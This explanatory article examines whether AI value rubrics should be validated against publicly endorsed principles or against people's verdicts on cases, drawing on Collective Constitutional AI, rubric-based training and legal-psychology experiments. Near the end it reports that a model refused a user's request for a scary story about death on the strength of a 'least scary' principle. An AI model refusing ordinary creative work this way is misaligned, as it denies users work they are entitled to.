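# Endorsed principles or verdicts on cases as the standard for validating AI value rubrics

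## What it means to validate a value rubric

A value rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring how well an AI system's answer respects stated values. Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to turn a general sense of good work into marks that a colleague could reproduce. Developers of language models now use them both to evaluate answers and to train the models. A review, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), names four properties that distinguish a rubric from a single overall mark: the criteria are explicit, they have a stated relation to one another, each is a separate unit, and graders can check each one independently and reproducibly.

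Developers sometimes ask the public which values a rubric should contain, and people usually answer with principles. A principle is a general statement about how an AI should behave, such as "respect the user's autonomy", that makes no reference to a particular conversation. People can also give verdicts, which are judgments of which answer or action is right in one described case. Someone may endorse the principle of autonomy and then read about a user who has chest pains and wants only advice on getting to sleep. That person may well prefer the answer that ignores the request and tells the user to call an ambulance. A difference like this between what a principle implies and the verdict people give is a divergence. To validate a rubric, a developer has to decide whether to check it against the principles people endorse or the verdicts they give.

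### From a consultation to a score

In a consultation, a sample of people usually write statements of the form "the AI should…" and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. The organisers keep the statements with broad support, merge duplicates and reword what remains for use in training. For example, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result is a constitution, a list of principles that developers use to train or steer a language model.

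Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed ten such projects, each of which had received $100,000 from OpenAI, and found that most of the teams asked people for abstract principles. A University of Washington team instead had participants choose between answers to described situations, on the model of case law. A consultation can also start from a text the company has already written. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company amended it in response to some of the disagreements.

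A grader cannot score an answer against "be helpful" without knowing what to look for, so someone has to break the principle into specific items. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They had a language model draft items from the text, each with a definition of the behaviour, a scoring scale, the source passage and guidance for the grader. They then reviewed the list several times against four requirements. The items together should cover the behaviours that matter. Each should describe only one behaviour. A higher score should always mean more of that behaviour, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback became separate items rather than two ends of one scale. Finally, the grader should be able to score the item from the information available. An answer that agrees with the user, for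 example, may be flattery or may be sincere, and the grader cannot tell which from the answer alone. For such items, the grader compares the answer with new answers to a version of the prompt that omits the user's stated opinion. The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60 per cent of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

The arithmetic is simple. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score of an answer y to a prompt x as a weighted sum over the K criteria c₁ to c_K:

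score(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + w₂ · s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y)

Each s is the grader's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. An answer that gets 1 on a criterion of weight 3 and 0.5 on a criterion of weight 2 scores 4. The grader is usually another language model.

In evaluation, the developer averages such scores over many prompts and compares models. In training, the score becomes the reward. Gaebler and colleagues generated several candidate answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and trained the model to imitate it. The other common method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise its expected score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied checklist-style rubrics as rewards in medicine and science. A bad rubric item does more damage in training than in evaluation,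 because the model learns to do whatever scores well.

A rubric's weights reflect values as much as its wording does. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also more harmful. Voting on statements one at a time does not settle that trade-off. The study's starting weights came from rankings that language models produced, guided by the constitution, so even a rubric made entirely of popular principles may contain priorities that nobody voted on.

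### Validation, and two numbers

Validating a measuring instrument means checking whether its results support their intended use. The usual way is to compare the results with a criterion, which is an outside measure of the same thing. (The lines of a rubric are also called criteria, but Gaebler and colleagues' term "items" avoids the confusion.) Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, give the example of a multiple-choice questionnaire for depression. The criterion might be a psychiatrist's diagnosis, in which case the questionnaire has criterion validity if its scores correlate with the diagnoses. They apply the same idea to AI, where a set of medical exam questions is a valid test of a model's diagnostic skill if the model's score predicts how accurately it diagnoses actual patients.

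Most people would accept that a diagnosis of depression outranks a questionnaire. But in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) warned that "in some situations the criterion is no more valid than the test." They imagined investigators checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, and finding that one psychiatrist had rated an otherwise easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That rating is not obviously better evidence than the drawing. An investigator who adopts a criterion accepts it as an adequate definition of what he is measuring, but he may later have reason to change his mind. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch, but they now trust it over touch when the two disagree.

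A value rubric is awkward to validate because it can be scored on two separate criteria, endorsement of its principles and agreement with verdicts on cases, and there is no consensus that either outranks the other.

endorsement rate = participants who agree with the principle ÷ participants who voted on it

pairwise accuracy = answer pairs in which the answer with the higher rubric score is the one the person preferred ÷ answer pairs judged

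The analyst has to make decisions when applying either formula. If 88 people agree, 4 disagree and 8 pass, the endorsement rate is 88 per cent with the passes in the denominator and about 96 per cent without them. For pairwise accuracy, the analyst has to decide how to treat ties, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) leaves out, and whose preference to count. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, the best possible rubric matches 70 per cent of individual choices and 100 per cent of majority choices, while random guessing matches 50 per cent of either.

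Pairwise accuracy also differs from the endorsement rate in that it measures the rubric itself rather than the principle behind it. Public support for a principle extends to the rubric only if the rubric expresses that principle faithfully.

### Translation, prediction and consistency

A principle, a rubric and a set of verdicts can be compared in three pairs, and discussions of rubrics often shift from one comparison to another.

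Comparing the rubric with the principle tests whether the rubric's items, as graders apply them, capture what people agreed to. Moats and Ganguly point out that it is not self-evident when an answer upholds a principle, or what to do when two principles conflict. Machine graders don't remove this difficulty. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which looks for a remedy in how courts read statutes, reports that different models tend to read the same text differently. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI the way social scientists measure abstract concepts, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend settling what a concept means before arguing about the instrument that measures it. In their example, text that demeans social groups, a critic might object that the definition leaves out common slurs or that the annotators had poor instructions,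 and each problem needs a different fix. Separating the two questions also lets people with no technical training join the argument over meaning. A member of the public who knows nothing about graders can still say whether "autonomy" includes the freedom to go without advice.

Comparing the rubric with the verdicts tests how well it predicts them, as measured by pairwise accuracy. The test doesn't use any principles, so a rubric that someone assembled by trial and error, without public consultation, could do very well.

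Comparing people's endorsed principles with their verdicts on cases tests whether the people are consistent and does not involve the rubric. The researcher needs both kinds of judgment, preferably from the same participants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data of this kind, in which people first said how much various qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated actual answers.

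If the rubric translates the principle faithfully and people's verdicts follow their principle, the rubric will predict those verdicts, apart from noise. If it predicts them badly, the translation is faulty, the verdicts diverge from the principle, or both, and a developer cannot tell which from pairwise accuracy alone.

A rubric can fail to predict people's verdicts simply because it mistranslates a principle they endorse. Suppose people endorse "respect the user's autonomy", and the person drafting the rubric turns this into "the answer carries out the request without adding advice". A user asks for a letter of resignation. One answer supplies the letter, and another supplies the same letter and mentions that it would be worth checking the notice period first. Most people prefer the second and see no conflict with autonomy, since the user still decides, but the first scores higher under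 the drafted item. People's verdict is consistent with their principle. The fault is in the item, which combines two behaviours, leaving the decision to the user and keeping quiet about risks. Gaebler and colleagues' requirement of one behaviour per item is meant to prevent this. The item should be redrafted, but a developer who looked only at the poor prediction might conclude that the public does not really value autonomy and throw out a sound principle.

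One way to find the fault is to give independent readers the principle and the two answers, and ask which answer fits the principle better. If their choices differ from the rubric's scores, the rubric mistranslates the principle. If their choices match the scores but the public still prefers the other answer, the public's verdicts conflict with the principle itself.

An error in translating a principle into a rubric can also offset a mismatch between the principle and people's verdicts. Suppose people endorse autonomy without qualification but abandon it when a life is at stake, and the drafter adds an exception for such cases without saying so. The exception makes the rubric less faithful to the principle but better at predicting the verdicts. High pairwise accuracy therefore does not prove that the translation is faithful.

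### Two rubrics for autonomy: an invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has two rubrics. Rubric A contains "respect the user's autonomy" with no exceptions, and Rubric B adds an exception for risk to life. The developer asks 100 participants whether they endorse each principle, then shows all of them the same 40 cases, each with two possible answers, and records which answer the majority prefers. In 15 of the cases somebody's life is at risk, as with the man with chest pains. The rubrics favour opposite answers in these 15 cases and the same answer in the other 25.

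| | Rubric A (no exception) | Rubric B (exception for risk to life) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who endorse the principle | 88 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Matches with the majority, no risk to life | 19 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Matches with the majority, risk to life | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Matches with the majority, all cases | 22 of 40 (55%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |

Which of the two rubrics does better depends on the criterion. Rubric A scores higher on endorsement, with 88 per cent against 61, but Rubric B scores higher on verdicts, with 77.5 per cent against 55. Rubric A's score on verdicts is hardly better than chance, since a coin would get 22 or more of the 40 cases right about one time in three.

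Since 88 of the 100 participants endorsed one principle and 61 endorsed the other, at least 49 must have endorsed both, although the two give opposite answers whenever a life is at risk. People can agree with two principles without deciding which takes priority. Many participants also judged cases against a principle they had endorsed. In each of the 12 cases where the majority went against Rubric A to protect a life, at least 51 people chose the protective answer, but only 12 people had not endorsed unqualified autonomy. At least 39 people in each case therefore endorsed the principle and judged against it. The counts cannot rule out that these people may have assumed an exception for protecting life when they endorsed the principle.

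Some of the misses may be faults of translation rather than divergences between principle and verdict. Suppose that both rubrics contain the badly drafted item about unrequested advice, and that it explains all six misses in the cases without risk to life. Redrafting it would raise Rubric A to 28 matches and Rubric B to 37 without changing either principle. Of Rubric A's 18 original misses, 6 would then be faults of translation and 12 would be divergences. The two kinds need different treatment, but the score of 55 per cent doesn't show how many there are of each.

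Anyone who uses verdicts as the standard also has to specify which cases the verdicts are on, because the choice of cases affects the result. Rubric B's lead comes entirely from the cases with a life at risk, where it matches the majority 80 per cent of the time and Rubric A does so 20 per cent of the time. Its overall lead is therefore 0.6 times the share of such cases in the sample. That share was 15 in 40 here, which gives the lead of 22.5 percentage points. If the developer had drawn cases from everyday conversations and only one in a hundred involved a risk to life, the lead would have been 0.6 of a percentage point, and the two rubrics would have looked equally good.

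There are four main views on which rubric the developer should use. The first is that a rubric should follow the principles people endorse, so a verdict that conflicts with them is a mistake that nobody should build into an AI system. The second is that a rubric should be judged by how well it predicts people's verdicts on cases, however popular its wording. The third is that people should adjust their principles and verdicts to each other until they cohere, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, and then judge the rubric against the result. The fourth is that principles and verdicts may not need to agree, because a principle can be pro tanto, meaning it always counts in favour of an action but other considerations can outweigh it.

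## Evidence that people judge cases against principles they endorse

In the invented example, at least 39 of 100 participants endorsed unqualified autonomy and then gave a verdict on a case that contradicted it. Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have found the same pattern in real data, on subjects from voting rights to criminal sentences. But the gap between endorsements and verdicts varies greatly by principle. Many of the best-known experiments also asked one group about the principle and another about the case, so no participant answered both.

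### Democratic principles and their applications

American political theorists of the 1950s commonly assumed that a democracy depends on broad agreement about fundamentals. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested this assumption by interviewing a random 1 per cent of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers asked them whether they agreed with five general statements about democracy, majority rule and minority rights, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy." Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each statement.

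Prothro and Grigg also gave the same voters ten statements that applied these principles, each chosen so that the principles imply a particular answer. For example, if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then a city should not let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects, because people who pay no tax are citizens too. Agreement did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten. On four, majorities in both towns gave the answer that contradicts the principles. They would have restricted such referendums to taxpayers, kept Communists from running for mayor, refused office to a Communist who had won the election, and denied the American Medical Association the right to organise doctors as a voting bloc. Race divided the two towns more than any other subject. Nearly everyone had agreed that people in a minority should be free to seek majority support, but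 42 per cent of the Tallahassee voters said a Black citizen should not be free to run for mayor.

Because the same people answered both sets of statements, the arithmetic from the invented example also gives the smallest possible share who were inconsistent here:

share who hold both ≥ share who endorse the principle + share whose answer contradicts it − 100%

At least 94.7 per cent of the voters endorsed each principle, but more than 50 per cent contradicted the relevant principle on each of the four statements, so at least 44.7 per cent held both positions each time. Education reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Better-educated voters gave democratic answers more often on all ten statements, yet 75.8 per cent of those in Ann Arbor wanted only taxpayers to vote. If they endorsed equal influence at the general rate, about seven in ten held both positions.

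A habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out could explain some of the gap, because all five general statements invited agreement and agreement was the undemocratic answer for six of the ten applied statements. It can't explain the result for the Medical Association, where the democratic answer was to agree and majorities in both towns did not.

A more serious limitation is that the applied statements are still fairly general. "Only taxpayers should vote" doesn't describe a particular referendum or citizen, so the study compares support for very general principles with support for somewhat narrower ones. Drafters narrow a principle by about the same amount when they turn it into rubric items. Prothro and Grigg's voters show that the public may reject an item that follows logically from a principle it has just endorsed, even without seeing a specific case.

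Answers to the applied statements also don't reliably predict what people do. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them.

More recent figures on free speech look similar but are weaker evidence about individuals. In a University of Massachusetts Lowell survey, 78 per cent agreed that they believed in free speech for all, whatever people's views. In a survey by Washington University in St. Louis, 37 per cent of Democrats and 16 per cent of Republicans supported burning or defacing the American flag. But these are separate surveys, and a person can defend someone's right to burn a flag without supporting the burning. Even within one survey, each of several positions can have majority support when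 few respondents hold them all.

### Endorsing deterrence, sentencing by desert

In their research on punishment, the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith and his colleagues asked the same participants about both general principles and a particular case. Two traditional justifications for punishment are deterrence, which aims to prevent future crimes, and retribution, which gives offenders what they deserve. *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants approved of both aims when asked in general terms. Carlsmith's team then had them set the punishment in a particular case, and looked at which facts affected the sentence.

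Under a retributive theory, the seriousness of the offence and any mitigating circumstances matter to the sentence. Under a deterrence theory, the chance of getting caught matters, because a rarely detected crime needs a heavier penalty to put people off. If a thief stands to gain £100 and the police catch one thief in two, a fine above £200 makes the theft unprofitable on average. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed £1,000. Publicity matters for deterrence too, because a punishment that nobody hears about deters few people. Participants' sentences followed the seriousness of the offence and the mitigating circumstances, but hardly changed with the probability of arrest or with whether other people would hear of the trial.

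Comparing the sentences people give across cases with different facts is a better test than a single contrary answer, because it shows which considerations they were using, while any one sentence could fit either theory. It doesn't quite show a contradiction, however. Someone who approves of two aims has not said how much weight each should get, so if he then sentences by desert alone, he has neglected one of his principles without breaking a rule he had accepted. Also, if each participant sentences only one version of a case, the insensitivity to deterrence can be seen only in the group's sentences, even though each participant also stated general views.

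### Why experimenters use separate groups

If one person answers both questions, the first answer may affect the second. Almeida and Struchiner (2025), in *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto*, illustrate the ideal experiment with a time machine. A researcher would ask three judges about a case in general terms, go back a few minutes, and ask the same judges about a detailed version, with no memory of the first question. Real experimenters instead randomly assign many people to the two versions, so that the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. Any sizeable difference in the answers must then come from the difference between the versions.

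Almeida and Struchiner use an experiment by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) as an example. Participants read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. When asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 per cent said no. Another version described Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. In this version, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible. The two answers cannot both be right, because if nobody in that universe can be fully morally responsible, Bill can't be either.

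The percentages come from different conditions, so they do not fully demonstrate that individuals are inconsistent. But random assignment allows the same arithmetic as before, assuming each group would have answered like the other if it had received the other question. Since 86 plus 72 is 158, at least 58 per cent of the population would deny responsibility in general if asked only that, and would hold Bill responsible if asked only about him. They need not hold both opinions at once. Many might drop one as soon as they noticed the conflict, and the experiment does not show how many would, or which opinion they would keep.

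The finding has held up reasonably well. Bystranowski and colleagues report that later studies of moral responsibility reached similar results, and that a project across several laboratories replicated two of them.

### Judges, clear rules and human dignity

Legal training might close the gap, because lawyers learn to apply a rule even when they dislike the result. *Legal Decision-Making and the Abstract/Concrete Paradox* (Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen, 2020) examined this in Brazil. The study assigned each of 197 participants to one of three levels of abstraction and gave them four legal problems written at that level. Further samples included law students and professional judges.

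Almeida and Struchiner give the wording of all three versions of one of the four problems, which concerned a law that requires a certificate of secondary education for entry to university. The most abstract version was about whether judges should make universities admit people who don't meet the requirement. The intermediate version described a student, still in her second year of secondary school, who had passed the national entrance exam but had no certificate. The most concrete version named her as Maria and specified her school, in the centre of Rio de Janeiro, and the law course that had accepted her. These names and places have no legal relevance, but including them let the researchers separate the effect of describing a case from identifiability, the tendency to respond more strongly to a person one can identify.

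Maria's problem and two others involved clear-cut rules. Struchiner and colleagues expected people to apply such rules literally when thinking in general, and to look for a fair outcome when judging a specific case. The fourth problem involved human dignity, a constitutional principle with at least two readings. The libertarian reading requires the state to respect people's free choices, including bad ones, while the paternalistic reading sometimes requires it to protect people from degrading themselves. In the test case, a man with dwarfism freely accepts pay from a bar to let customers throw him for sport. A similar dispute from France reached the United Nations Human Rights Committee in 2002. The researchers predicted that people would favour the libertarian reading in general and the paternalistic one in the case.

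As predicted, people were more willing to set aside a clear rule, and to restrict the man's choice, when they had a described case to decide. Experienced judges shifted in much the same way as lay people. The researchers also measured two kinds of empathy with a standard questionnaire. The ability to take another person's point of view did not predict the answers. But participants who scored high on empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in difficulty, were the most affected by the change from abstract to concrete. This suggests that feeling for the people in the cases accounts for at least some of the shift.

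Human dignity is a peculiar principle to test in this way because, as Struchiner and Hannikainen (2016) point out in *A insustentável leveza do ser*, lawyers agree that it is important but not on what it means. A person can endorse dignity without choosing between its libertarian and paternalistic readings, so a paternalistic verdict conflicts with the libertarian answer given in the abstract, but not with dignity itself. "Respect the user's autonomy" is clearer than "protect human dignity", but many principles from public consultations are no more specific than dignity.

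### The comparison with Poland

Brazil might be a special case, since its judges have unusual freedom to look past the text of a rule. Struchiner and Hannikainen describe a patient who was going blind and asked the state to pay for treatment in Cuba that the health service's rules did not cover. The Brazilian council of ophthalmology had advised that the treatment was ineffective, but two judges of the Superior Court of Justice ruled for him on grounds of dignity. One of them later joined the Supreme Court with wide support. In Poland's formalist tradition, judges are supposed to follow the plain meaning of a rule even when there are good arguments for departing from it. Defenders of formalism say it protects judges from bias. If so, Polish judges should decide cases more consistently with the principles they endorse than Brazilian judges do.

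Bystranowski and colleagues first checked that Polish and Brazilian judges differ as their reputations suggest. They asked 133 law graduates, mostly academics, to compare their own country's judges with judges abroad on a seven-point scale of formalism, where 4 meant about the same. Ratings averaged 4.67 for Polish judges and 3.00 for Brazilian judges. The team then adapted the four problems to Polish law and gave them to 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 undergraduates in other subjects. As in Brazil, each person saw the problems at only one level of abstraction.

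The gap appeared again, with support for intervention (a decision to set aside a rule or to restrict the man's choice) rising from 36 per cent in the abstract version to 44 per cent in the intermediate version and 48 per cent in the concrete one. By the earlier arithmetic, at least 12 per cent of people would oppose intervention in general but support it for a named person. The figure could be as high as 48 per cent if some people shift in the other direction and cancel part of the change. This result is much weaker than the one for Nichols and Knobe's universe.

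Neither training nor legal culture had a detectable effect on the gap. The data were about 193 times as likely if expertise had no effect as if it had one, and about 50 times as likely if country had no effect. The evidence is weaker for the professionals, for whom the ratio for country was only about 5. Among the Polish judges, the intermediate version differed reliably from the abstract one, but the fully concrete version did not.

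The averages also hide large differences between the four problems:

| Percentage favouring intervention in Poland | Abstract | Intermediate | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| University entry without a school certificate | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Police recruit without a preferred degree | 28 | 29 | 39 |
| Public payment for an unlisted medicine | 60 | 50 | 51 |
| Human dignity | 20 | 61 | 53 |

Most of the effect comes from the principle of human dignity. Without it, average support for intervention goes from 42 per cent in the abstract version to 39 per cent in the intermediate version and 46 per cent in the concrete one. The Polish data are therefore good evidence of a gap for one vague principle, but weak evidence for clear rules.

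Even the dignity result is hard to interpret, because the question changes between versions. The abstract version asked whether public authorities should restrict people who choose to humiliate themselves. The other two asked whether a court should annul a city council's existing ban on throwing people with dwarfism. Someone could consistently oppose such bans and still think a court should leave an elected council's decision alone. Answering "no" also favours freedom in the abstract version but restriction in the other two. Bystranowski and colleagues say only that they count "no" as intervention for this problem. Their table makes sense as a replication only if they coded the abstract answers by their meaning.

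Added detail can also supply reasons. The abstract university problem left out the student's excellent exam results, and the abstract police problem left out that a candidate had done very well in every test. These facts don't affect the legal rule, but they are sensible reasons to sympathise with an exception. In the medicine problem, the abstract version contained the strongest reason, since it described the drugs as necessary to cure specific individuals, while the detailed versions emphasised the cost. That could be why support for payment was higher in the abstract version.

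Empathy also played a different part in Poland, where more empathic participants favoured intervention slightly more often at every level of abstraction. Because empathy raised support for the principle and the case equally, it cannot explain the difference between the two.

A recent experiment on health care also suggests that concrete wording does not always push people in one direction. Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög (2025), in *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?*, asked 1,404 people in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with three principles from Swedish law for setting priorities in health care. They fixed their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Half the participants read abstract wording and half read concrete wording. "Resources should be distributed according to needs", for example, became a statement that more should go to people with the most severe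 illnesses and the worst quality of life. Concrete wording lowered support for distribution by need, raised support for cost-effectiveness, and did not reliably change support for equal human dignity. The wording explained between 4 and 5 per cent of the variation in answers for the first two principles.

Strand and colleagues tested statements of principle and did not ask for verdicts on patients, so their result is mainly about translating principles into more specific ones. Making a principle more specific can gain or lose public support, depending on the principle. Here the specific version also narrows the meaning, since a person with a mild illness may still have needs. Some participants may have rejected the narrower rule but still believed the broader one.

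### Showing people both versions

Struchiner and colleagues also had participants judge the abstract and concrete versions together or one after the other, to find out what people think of the discrepancy once they can see it. People who regard it as a mistake should make their answers consistent, while people who think the details of the case justify a different answer should keep their answers different.

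According to Bystranowski and colleagues, legally trained participants in Struchiner and colleagues' study preferred to give consistent answers. Struchiner and colleagues themselves concluded, more cautiously, that no single pattern held across lay people and experts, or across their exploratory studies and the confirmatory ones that followed. The preference for consistency is therefore weak evidence that people, on reflection, disown either their principles or their verdicts.

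When the same people answer several questions, earlier questions can affect later answers, a problem that using separate groups avoids. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports three studies, covering civil and criminal law, in which participants decided cases in sequence. They judged one case differently when it came second, but order had little effect on their judgment of the other. In the first study, the earlier case made the later answer more similar to it, and in the other two it made the later answer less similar. So a researcher who asks everyone about the principle before the case may create agreement or disagreement between the two answers through question order alone.

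This objection applies to Prothro and Grigg's interviews and to the AI preference data that Chen and colleagues analysed, where the stated priorities came first. Only a large order effect could produce all of Prothro and Grigg's gap of at least 44.7 percentage points, but order effects could easily produce a gap of a few points. Researchers can reduce the risk by randomising the order and leaving a week or two between the questions.

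### Breaking a principle or making an exception to it

Even if a study avoids all these problems and finds people who endorse a rule and then decide a case against it, they may not have judged against anything they believe. The legal philosopher Luís Matricardi (2025) makes this criticism of the Brazilian and Polish experiments in *Verdadeiras exceções. Almeida e Struchiner e a pesquisa experimental no direito*, arguing that the experiments fail to separate violations of a norm from exceptions to it.

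Matricardi gives the example of a mother who tells her son that he must stay in at weekends if he gets a bad mark. The boy gets one, looks miserable, and she lets him go out. She has no justification that fits her other beliefs, and she may feel that she has let herself down. Matricardi calls this a violation. If the house next door catches fire and she orders her son outside, she again departs from her rule, but this is a genuine exception because she can justify it completely. She had not thought of fires when she made the rule, and the case has taught her something about when it should apply.

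An exception can also be implicit from the start. Most people who say that lying is wrong already know that they would lie to prevent a serious injustice, but they leave this out because listing every exception would be tedious in ordinary conversation. When they approve of a particular lie, their verdict conflicts only with the wording of the principle.

A participant who supports the certificate requirement and then votes to admit Maria may have given in to sympathy, noticed a consideration they had overlooked, or assumed all along that the rule allowed exceptions for outstanding students. The researcher records the same "yes" in each case. Prothro and Grigg came close to this point when they conceded that a city might have good reasons to let only taxpayers vote on certain projects. They counted support for that restriction as inconsistent because the principle as worded has no qualifications,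 but a voter who agreed with it in an interview may well have meant it with several.

Matricardi accepts that the experimenters' conclusions are probably correct but objects that their data do not establish them. His criticism also undermines the comparison between countries. Equal percentages in Brazil and Poland would not show equal inconsistency if the Brazilians were mostly breaking the rule and the Poles were mostly applying exceptions they had always taken for granted.

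The criticism has less force against Nichols and Knobe. Their participants said that nobody in the described universe could be fully responsible, which leaves no room for an unstated exception for Bill. But people who endorse a principle about how to behave rarely mean it without qualification. To tell an unstated exception from a real conflict with the principle, a researcher would have to ask participants more than whether they agree with it. Before seeing any cases, participants could say whether the principle has exceptions and what they are. Those who later decide a case against it could say whether they would now reword the principle or whether they think their decision was wrong.

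## The view that endorsed principles should be the standard

A participant who learns that his verdict on a case contradicts his own principle may conclude that the verdict was wrong. People who want rubrics to follow endorsed principles think he would usually be right.

People who hold this view do not have to claim that the public's principles are true. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair and would endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the correct moral theory and build it into machines.

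### Authorisation and publicity

Someone who votes on a principle for an AI system knows they are helping to decide how that system should behave. Huang and colleagues told their participants that the exercise would produce rules for training a chatbot. A developer who infers a rule from someone's preference between two answers, and then applies it to other users, treats that person as having chosen the rule when they only compared the answers.

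The inference is also uncertain, because many rules can explain one preference. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers both admit to not understanding and ask what the user means. The annotator preferred the longer one, explaining in writing that the shorter one sounded dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English. Someone who saw only the choice might guess that the annotator likes detail and infer a rule in favour of longer answers, which would match the choice but miss the reason for it.

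Gabriel adds that people often choose badly. Out of ignorance or addiction, they choose things that harm them. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how other people should live. People who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they are used to it. Gabriel is objecting to the preferences that people reveal through their behaviour. These differ from verdicts, since a person can judge an answer to be right without wanting it for himself. But developers often collect verdicts by asking people which answer they prefer, so the objection applies to much of their data.

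Endorsed principles can be mistaken too, but anyone can read a principle and dispute it. If a developer publishes "respect the user's autonomy", critics can object before anyone trains a model on it. They can't review a hundred thousand recorded preferences that way. Bell and colleagues see this openness as an attraction of written constitutions. They judge constitutions partly by Lon Fuller's requirement that rules be general, clear and coherent, and by John Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone who lives under it. A written principle still needs a justification. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives AI systems too little guidance when they deal with several parties, and that its defenders neglect the need to justify it.

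Developers can also choose the conditions under which people endorse principles. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that did this, with 2,508 participants. Rawls's veil of ignorance has people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and to endorse such principles on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the difference to greater concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk. A consultation can therefore reduce the influence of self-interest, but the result also means that what people endorse depends on how the organisers ask.

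Even a well-run vote may give principles little authority on questions where reasonable people disagree. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that constitutional methods provide neither adequate justification nor political legitimacy on such questions. They raise the same objection to crowdsourcing and training on human feedback, so their argument is not a reason for a developer to switch from principles to verdicts.

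### From public votes to a trained model

Collective Constitutional AI was, as far as Huang and colleagues knew, the first project to train a language model on principles collected from the public. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants saw some sample statements and had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

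To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

If 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other accept a statement, it scores 0.765. If 99 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second accept it, it scores only 0.594, although nearly 80 per cent of all participants agree with it when the groups are equal in size. The formula keeps a large group from overriding a smaller one. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results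 as 75 principles for comparing answers.

Finally, they trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. In this training method, a model uses the principles to criticise and revise answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices serve as feedback for further training.

The participants authorised less than the finished constitution suggests. Even if every vote went to the 275 statements that survived moderation, each received about 139 votes on average, from roughly one participant in seven. Nobody voted on the final list of 75. The researchers chose the cut-off and the wording, and they acknowledge that these were matters of judgment.

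The two models did equally well on general knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Paid raters from a data-labelling company held conversations with the models, compared their answers, and found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. But these raters had not voted on the principles, and they were not judging whether the answers followed the principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model obeys its constitution. They also never asked the participants for verdicts on answers from the public's model, so the study cannot show whether participants would have approved of those answers.

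One example suggests that some voters would not have endorsed a principle if they had seen how a model would apply it. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, and the other model wrote one. People who voted against scary answers may have been thinking of threats and alarming advice, not ghost stories. If endorsed principles are the standard, the refusal is correct unless the voters change the wording. A more plausible defence of this view is that the model misapplied the principle, but nobody can confirm that without asking the voters.

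### Treating like cases alike

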